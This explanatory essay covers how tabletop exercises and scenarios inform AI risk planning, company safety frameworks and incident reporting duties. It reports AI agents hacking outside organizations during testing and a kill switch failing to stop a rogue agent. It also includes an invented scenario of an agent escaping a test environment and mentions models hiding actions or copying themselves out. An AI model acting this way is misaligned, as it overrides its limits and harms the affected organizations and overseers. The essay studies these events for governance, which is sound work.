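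The facilitators have also compared the game with later events. It anticipated the popularity of new AI products, though not ChatGPT specifically. It focused on big firms and gave too small a role to startups, which developed many of the most innovative systems, and to companies promoting open models. The comparison is useful, but the designers were grading their own work and chose what to compare after the events. *AI 2027* was also self-graded, but its specific predictions made it possible to measure how far reality had fallen behind the scenario. Those grades cover the scenario's forecasts, not the advice that players gave in exercises.

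RAND's aims for its games are more modest. A well-run set of games can show where experts agree and disagree, as Girven hopes. But RAND's lists of missing capabilities can't show how often AI agents would attack or whether the suggested responses would stop them.

Nobody seems to have independently compared the findings of AI exercises with later events. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is a poor check, even though participants in Robot Insurgency had expected trouble identifying an attacker, because someone who looks through a long list of findings after an event can usually find one that fits. A fair test would require organizers to publish conditional predictions beforehand, such as "If AI agents break into a US company, it will take the company more than 48 hours to learn whose they are." Outsiders could then record both hits and misses after every serious incident.

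### Anchoring, availability and vivid stories

*The Rise of the Futurists*, a Brookings Institution paper (Montgomery and Nelson, 2020), explains how scenarios can distort policy even when nobody assigns them probabilities. One problem is anchoring, in which people start from an initial estimate or story and adjust too little. Using several scenarios helps only if people don't fix on one of them. Government agencies that commission work on a particular scenario can make this worse, because they tend to overestimate its likelihood.

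Availability bias means judging an event's likelihood by how easily it comes to mind. Planners who rely on familiar examples prepare for a repeat of past events. In AI policy, they might concentrate on systems already in use and overlook new ones that could be more disruptive. They may also reject a scenario as implausible because it is unfamiliar.

People also often judge a vivid, detailed story more likely than a simpler one, even though each extra event can only make it less likely. This error is called the conjunction fallacy. Fear makes the problem worse because people frightened by an outcome may stop asking how likely it is.

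These errors can affect policy. Montgomery and Nelson cite a finding that 90 percent of RAND's nuclear war scenarios in 1960 assumed a surprise attack on the United States, which was very unlikely. Preparing for such an attack encouraged the government to keep weapons ready for immediate launch, which increased the risk of accidental war. President Bill Clinton increased biodefense spending after reading a novel with a biologically implausible premise, though the extra spending may still have been sensible.

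There are remedies for each problem, but few have had a direct test:

| Problem | Remedy | Evidence for the remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring on one scenario | Use several, and collect final judgments after participants have considered them all | Mixed: transportation experts chose more flexible options, but people forecasting demand still favored one scenario |
| Relying on familiar or one-sided information | Have experts with different views check the briefing | Indirect: one-sided information changes people's scenarios, but a balanced briefing might not fully correct this |
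| Fear of an extreme outcome | Include more ordinary scenarios, and have someone else estimate the probabilities | Mostly argument and historical examples |
| Detail making a story seem likelier | Record estimates before and after, and check that they add up | Arithmetic exposes an impossible total, but not which estimate is wrong |
| Overconfidence | Ask participants for the reasons behind their estimates | Giving reasons often improves accuracy about probabilities, but reasons for extreme outcomes can backfire |
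| Framing | Have participants use scenarios before they choose | An experiment with 252 students found less framing bias |

Montgomery and Nelson also recommend a "minimal rewrite of the future", which avoids heroic assumptions about technology, organizations or politics. For example, they warn against scenarios that need machine-learning methods that don't exist yet. This advice is risky when applied to AI capabilities. An organizer who followed it strictly in 2020 could easily have ruled out much of what AI can do in 2026. The designers of Intelligence Rising did better by exceeding their own estimates. The advice works better for people and institutions. A scenario can assume a large jump in AI capability and still include a ministry that takes months to hire staff, a company that protects its profits and an official who sleeps through a phone call.

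### A test for a finished exercise

A reader who can't repeat an exercise can still ask four questions about it:

1. **What would have counted as the policy failing?** For the shutdown order, the organizers might have written beforehand that it fails if the provider needs more than six hours to suspend the model's account. If they set no such standard, they could describe almost any result as a success.
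2. **What surprised the organizers?** They should be able to show what they expected before the session. If nothing surprised them, they may have known the answer already or steered participants toward it.
3. **What did another group find?** A second group should test the same policy without seeing the first group's results, preferably with a different facilitator. This matters most for claims about how governments would behave.
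4. **What did anyone change as a result?** A good answer names the person responsible, the change and the date. "The exercise raised awareness" is a poor answer unless someone measured awareness and compared it with that of people who didn't take part.

RAND's Robot Insurgency does fairly well on the third question because four groups played it, although the same team ran every session. The first question barely applies, since participants were looking for missing plans rather than testing an existing one. Intelligence Rising partly answers the second question, because its facilitators hadn't expected players' beliefs to change so much. It doesn't yet answer the third, since no other team has tested its main findings with a game of its own.

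An exercise's findings can be right even if the answer to the fourth question is bad, as Cygnus showed. In that case, it is worth asking the sponsor why nothing happened before paying for another exercise.

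## Where exercises suit frontier developers

An exercise suits a frontier developer's question if the right people could settle it by making a decision. For example, if nobody knows who may shut down a model at night, the company can appoint someone before the session ends. But someone has to test the model to find out whether it can break into a bank's computer systems.

| Question | Does an exercise suit it? | Reason |
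|---|---|---|
| Who may stop a model or a test? | Yes | The company can assign the authority itself |
| Whom must the company tell, and when? | Yes | Participants can check their answer against real contracts, laws and phone numbers |
| Should it shut down a model that customers depend on? | Yes | Someone has to weigh one harm against another, though only a live test can show whether the shutdown works |
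| What should it tell governments and rivals? | Yes, if they take part | Employees can only guess how outsiders would respond |
| Will it keep a safety rule that costs money? | Partly | Participants can find loopholes, but they have no money at stake |
| Does a model have a dangerous capability? | No | The answer depends on the model, not on anyone's opinion |
| Does a safeguard work? | No | Someone has to attack it |

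### Decisions worth rehearsing

Exercises are easiest to apply to questions about who has authority. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer jointly decide whether a risk assessment is good enough and what to do with the model. Version 3.4, in force since July, has no rule for what happens if they disagree. An organizer could write a scenario in which they disagree, and the company could then add a tie-breaker.

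Notification suits an exercise because different people have the necessary information. A lawyer knows the reporting deadlines, a security engineer knows what happened, and a sales manager may have the only contact at the affected company. Participants should try to reach that contact, because a contact list that looks complete may be out of date.

The decision to shut down a model is also worth rehearsing. Suppose a model that a hospital relies on has begun to hide some of its actions. Participants can work out how much warning the hospital needs and who would take responsibility for a false alarm. But they may assume that the shutdown command works. Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout* mentions a case in which a "kill switch" failed to stop a rogue agent and a startup had to pause its testing. The developer should try the command on test machines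 before the exercise and tell participants the result.

Communication is harder to rehearse alone, because employees playing ministers will tend to think like employees. A real official might ask for something nobody at the company expected, such as a copy of the model. Bringing in rivals raises the competition-law problems discussed earlier, so a rival's former employee may have to play its part.

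Exercises are only partly suited to studying conflicts between safety and commercial pressure. An executive who delays a product for three months in a game loses no customers, and might decide differently if a real rival were about to take them. An exercise is therefore poor evidence that a company will follow its safety policy, but it can show how the company might get around it. To look for loopholes, the organizer could ask one participant to get the model released on time without breaking the letter of the policy.

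### Questions that need measurement

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes how the company assessed whether Astra, then an upcoming model, was dangerously good at hacking. After several days of evaluations, and with expert assessments, OpenAI concluded on August 6 that it couldn't rule out "critical" cyber capabilities, and it said so publicly the next day. An exercise could have prepared the company to make that announcement quickly, but staff couldn't have reached the finding through debate alone.

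Developers can also test safeguards directly. Anthropic wanted an internal method that could find jailbreaks, which are ways around a model's safeguards, at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders in its bug bounty program. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), Anthropic built an automated system and compared it with bounties run against its biological weapons filters between April 20 and September 11. It declared the goal complete in October. Anthropic evaluated its own system, but outsiders with access could repeat the comparison, which they couldn't do with a panel's opinion.

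If a safeguard stops 300 independent attacks in a row, that is fairly good evidence that it lets through less than 1 percent of attacks, at least for attacks of that kind. A safeguard that let through 1 percent would have a 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 percent, chance of stopping all 300. The opinions of 300 experts would be much weaker evidence if they all relied on the same mistaken assumption about how attackers behave.

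An exercise becomes useful again when the measurements are inconclusive. In February, Anthropic (2026) wrote that it was getting harder to rule out that its models had crossed one of its thresholds for automating AI research, and that doing so took more subjective judgment than it would like. The current version of that threshold can be met if AI progress reaches double its earlier rate, automation plausibly explains much of the increase, and further acceleration seems likely. METR's November estimate for Anthropic was close to that rate but too imprecise to show whether it had been reached. Participants can't determine the true rate, but they can decide who should judge whether the threshold has been crossed, and whether to treat it as crossed while the doubt remains.

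### If-then commitments in company frameworks

Anthropic published the first safety framework of this kind in 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The original made a strong if-then commitment to pause development and deployment if Anthropic couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next capability level. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea, explains in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that one aim was to create urgency. A company that has publicly said it needs a protection will try hard to have it ready, because falling short would be embarrassing. This can work even if the promise isn't ironclad.

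Others thought the promise was firmer than that. In a comment on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a critic recalls Anthropic employees describing the policy as an explicit commitment that outsiders should hold the company to. An exercise can reveal such disagreements early. The organizer could describe a borderline case and ask 20 employees to write privately whether the policy requires the company to stop. If 11 say yes and 9 say no, the company needs to clarify the rule.

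Version 3.0, published in February 2026, dropped the unconditional promise to pause. Anthropic argued that if careful developers paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Its present commitments to delay depend on its competitors and apply to "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the threshold for automating AI research:

| Situation | What Anthropic has committed to |
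|---|---|
| There is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model | Delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, has contained the risk | Delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs |
| A close competitor has weak protections | No commitment to delay, though it may choose to |
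| The evidence is unclear | Use its best judgment |

The commitments may not apply often. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said US AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If "soon" means within six months, Anthropic will rarely have a clear lead, and one careless rival is enough to rule out the second case. An exercise could begin with Anthropic well ahead, and participants could then learn that a rival with weak protections is three months behind. They would have to decide whether the delay ends, how good the evidence must be and who judges it.

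Exercises could also test who can overrule management. Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must approve a decision to go ahead if it relies heavily on the argument that rivals create similar risks anyway. But the Responsible Scaling Officer, one of the two people making the decision, also interprets the policy, and so would apparently judge whether the decision needs the board's approval. A participant with orders to release on time would probably find this kind of loophole.

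AINews' *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race* notes that, under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI has said it would first confirm that the risks had changed and would acknowledge the adjustment publicly. In an exercise, a rival could release such a system on a Friday, and the sales team could ask to drop a safeguard by Monday. Participants would find out whether anyone could examine the rival's safeguards that quickly.

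Some scenarios don't fit under any one rule. Mengesha points out that company frameworks sort their triggers by type of hazard and have no explicit response to a cyberattack that spreads into a laboratory's biosafety systems. The cybersecurity and biology teams could each expect the other to take charge.

Anthropic has already faced these questions. In November 2026, it activated part of its policy, according to a Financial Times report summarized in Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026). Soon after its stock market debut on November 19, the company also postponed the initial training of its latest model by at least six weeks, until January. Amodei said that no particular incident had prompted the delay and that it would last longer if safety progress was unsatisfactory.

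The delay shows that Anthropic can slow down voluntarily. It is weaker evidence that the company would do so at great expense, since its shares rose almost 16 percent on the day of the announcement. A useful exercise would begin in January, with the security work finished, mixed results on whether the model behaves as intended, and a better model just released by a rival. If participants wrote down beforehand what progress would satisfy them, they would find it harder to lower the standard later.

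### What the law requires

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is voluntary, but developers can follow it to show compliance with the AI Act. Signatories must write risk scenarios for each systemic risk they identify. They must always consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. These scenarios are part of a company's risk analysis, and the company can write them without rehearsing a response.

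California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks and how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents. They must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally. The law doesn't require scenarios in this form.

| Rule | Type of incident | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code | Serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
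| EU Code | Serious cybersecurity breach, including a model copying itself out | 5 days |
| EU Code | A death | 10 days |
| EU Code | Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights | 15 days |
| SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days |
| SB 53 | Critical safety incident with an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours |

The EU deadlines start when the developer becomes aware of its model's involvement, and the duty also covers cases where the developer has good reason to suspect that the model was the cause. An exercise can test whether the company could meet the two-day deadline while its engineers still disagreed about whether the model was involved.

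Companies often keep their legal commitments apart from their voluntary ones. The Frontier Governance Framework (OpenAI, 2026), published in May, explains how the company's practices fit the two sets of rules. Anthropic also addresses SB 53 in separate documents. A critic quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* complains that Anthropic's compliance framework has no binding provisions on the internal use of models. If so, the company could break some promises in its voluntary policy without breaking the law. Participants should bring both the compliance framework and the voluntary policy, and note which one, if either, covers each decision they make.

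### What companies are known to do

*AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026), published by Axios in October 2026, reported that top executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies were privately working through scenarios for a public and political revolt after an AI catastrophe. They expected the cause to be a large cyberattack that cut off banking, the internet or even power and water. Many industry insiders told Axios they expected a major event within six to 12 months.

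An OpenAI spokesperson said the company "conducts preparedness exercises where teams discuss and work through a range of potential scenarios" and doesn't treat the scenarios as inevitable. So OpenAI has confirmed that it holds exercises, but not that they concern a political revolt. Anthropic declined to comment. Digital Trends' *AI companies expect a catastrophic AI incident* and Tom's Hardware repeat the Axios report without separate evidence.

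The planning may simply be prudent. Large companies often prepare for emergencies, and it would be odd for executives who expect a catastrophe to make no plans for one. Congress may also act quickly after a disaster. A Democratic aide told Axios that the parties had cooperated during COVID and the 2008 financial crisis. If the disaster were a cyberattack, a rushed law might order companies to turn off every AI system, including those defending networks against it. Congress would probably write a better law if someone had explained this risk beforehand.

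But the companies could also be preparing to shape the law in their own interest. According to Curi, the planning focuses mainly on quickly educating members of Congress. Executives know that regulation can't pass now, but they want to influence the policies that leaders will turn to after the first catastrophe. The planners assume that Democrats will try to shut down AI and will face obstacles, including the economy's dependence on building AI infrastructure. A company could cite those obstacles as arguments against strict rules. Anthropic has already shared a draft bill with Congress that critics say would override significant parts of state law.

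Both readings are probably partly right, since a company can honestly believe that the law it prefers is also best for the public. The best evidence of how much each explains is what the exercises produce. If they lead to tested shutdowns and agreements to warn hospitals, the companies are preparing for the disaster itself. If they lead only to briefings for Congress, lobbying is the more likely purpose. A company could reduce the suspicion by publishing its proposals for emergency laws now, so that unions, state governments and rivals have time to criticize them.

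### An agent in another organization's system

Incidents in 2026 provide a realistic scenario for a developer's own exercise. In this invented version, an agent leaves a closed test environment during a security evaluation and enters another organization's system:

| Hour | What the company knows | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | An alarm shows traffic from the test environment to an outside address | May the engineer on duty stop the test without asking anyone? |
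| 1 | The test has stopped, but 40 others use the same setup | Should the company stop them too and delay a release? |
| 3 | The agent entered a system belonging to someone else | Who takes charge, and who preserves the records? |
| 6 | The system belongs to a public agency abroad, and nobody knows what the agent copied | Should the company call the agency now or investigate first? |
| 12 | The agent may have copied personal data | Which governments should it tell, and may anyone open the files to check? |
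| 24 | A contractor built the test environment, and other developers use it | Should it warn its rivals? |
| 48 | The cause is still unclear | Who must agree before testing restarts? |
| 72 | A journalist asks about the incident | Should the company blame the setup, the model or both? |

The decision at hour 6 is probably the most important. Lawyers may want to wait until they know exactly what happened, but the agency can't protect itself in the meantime. Suppose an unnecessary warning costs everyone involved a total of $50,000 and a late one could cost the agency $5 million. An early warning is then worthwhile if the chance that it prevents the loss is above 1 percent. The company can therefore warn the agency without knowing much, as long as it says what is still uncertain.

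The public record differs considerably from this timetable. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists several of the year's incidents. Hugging Face detected the intrusion into its systems about a week before OpenAI announced on July 21 that its AI was responsible. Anthropic's staff reviewed 141,000 evaluation runs and found that Claude had hacked three organizations, which the company announced on July 30. Google's Gemini hacked three companies in May, and Google disclosed this on September 18, after an inquiry by the Wall Street Journal.

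In the Australian case, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance system, in June. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the government didn't hear of it until September. That is a delay of at least two months, compared with six hours in the invented timetable. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". A company that decides whom to call by estimating the damage would therefore have misjudged how the government would react.

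A delay this long can come from discovering a breach late or from reporting it late. The timetable above tests only reporting, because it starts with a working alarm. An organizer should run other versions too. In one, the victim calls the company first, as could have happened with Hugging Face. In another, a reviewer finds the intrusion in records that are two months old. In a third, outsiders accuse the company without being sure. On September 28, for example, the AI evaluator Transluce reported attempts to hack a Canadian government website. It said they resembled earlier activity by OpenAI's agents but didn't confidently attribute them to the company. Participants could use this third version to test how long it takes to search their records and rule out their agents.

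The later decisions also have precedents. Meta said that a "misconfiguration" during testing by Irregular, an outside security company, had given its model access to the internet. That is a good reason to include the contractor in the exercise and to check its contract for a duty to report problems. Anthropic told Congress that its incidents were best understood as the result of misconfiguration, not as evidence of misaligned goals, and later walked the letter back, according to the critic quoted by Mowshowitz. If asked about the cause at hour 72, the company may be safest saying that it doesn't yet know.

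Participants who worked only from a list of Californian and European requirements could meet every deadline and still fail to notify the Australian government, whose system the agent had entered. A company has to send its SB 53 reports to California and its reports under the EU Code to European authorities, but neither set of rules requires it to notify Australia. Australian law might add other duties.

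### Who should run the exercise

A company's own staff can use real records, duty rosters and unreleased models in an exercise. They may also speak more freely if nobody outside will hear them. But they work for the executives whose decisions they are testing. An employee is unlikely to write a scenario in which the chief executive hides an incident to protect a stock offering, although an outsider might consider it an obvious choice.

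Outsiders can ask such questions, but they know less and depend on what the company shows them. METR's review of Anthropic is a useful precedent because METR's researchers could examine internal data and interview staff. But Anthropic had invited them, and it redacted the most important evidence from the public version. Amodei now wants evaluators inside AI companies to have "employee-like access" and assess safety practices independently. Such an evaluator could watch an internal exercise without first learning the company's systems.

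Anthropic's standards for reviewers of its risk reports would also suit people who observe its exercises. Neither the reviewing organization nor the individual reviewers can have a financial interest in the company, and the individual reviewers can't be close to anyone who works there. Their income shouldn't depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies. They may publish their disagreements, but not confidential information. The company chooses the reviewers, but the Long-Term Benefit Trust has to approve its choice.

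Running an exercise jointly with a government lets both sides find out whom they would actually call. But it also puts a possible regulator in the room, so the company's lawyers may tell people to say as little as possible. The White House's voluntary review scheme may offer a convenient time for a joint session. It can give the federal government up to 30 days of early access to a new model, according to Axios' *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario* (2026). During that period, both sides have a particular model to discuss and can still change how the company releases it.

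A good order is to run a private internal session first, fix the obvious faults, and then hold a joint session with officials and an organization that an AI agent might harm, such as a hospital. An independent observer should attend both. This matters most when the exercise covers commercial pressure or plans to influence Congress, because the company then has the most reason to judge itself leniently.

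### What a company should publish

Companies already publish a fair amount about risk. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) includes the limits of its own analysis and how the company monitors its models internally. The company has also published cases where it didn't follow its policy exactly, including a set of evaluations that finished three days late and a passage with two possible readings. But its Responsible Scaling Policy doesn't mention incident exercises, and OpenAI's statement to Axios doesn't disclose what the company learned from its exercises or changed because of them.

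A developer could publish most of what outsiders need without helping an attacker:

| Publish | Keep confidential |
|---|---|
| The type of scenario, and what would have counted as failure | Details that would help someone repeat the attack |
| Who ran the exercise and which roles took part, including any outsiders | Names and private contact details |
| How many faults participants found, and how many the company has fixed or missed its deadline for fixing | Any fault that an attacker could still use |
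| Changes to the company's framework, and who is responsible for them | Exact triggers that someone could exploit |
| The observer's statement, including disagreements | Trade secrets, with a note that the company has removed something |

The share of faults a company fixes on time is more informative than the number it finds, provided the observer confirms the repairs. The number can mislead because a company that looks harder will find more faults. After a real incident, the company should also publish when it detected the problem, understood it, told the victim and told each government. Readers could then compare those times with the ones from its last exercise.
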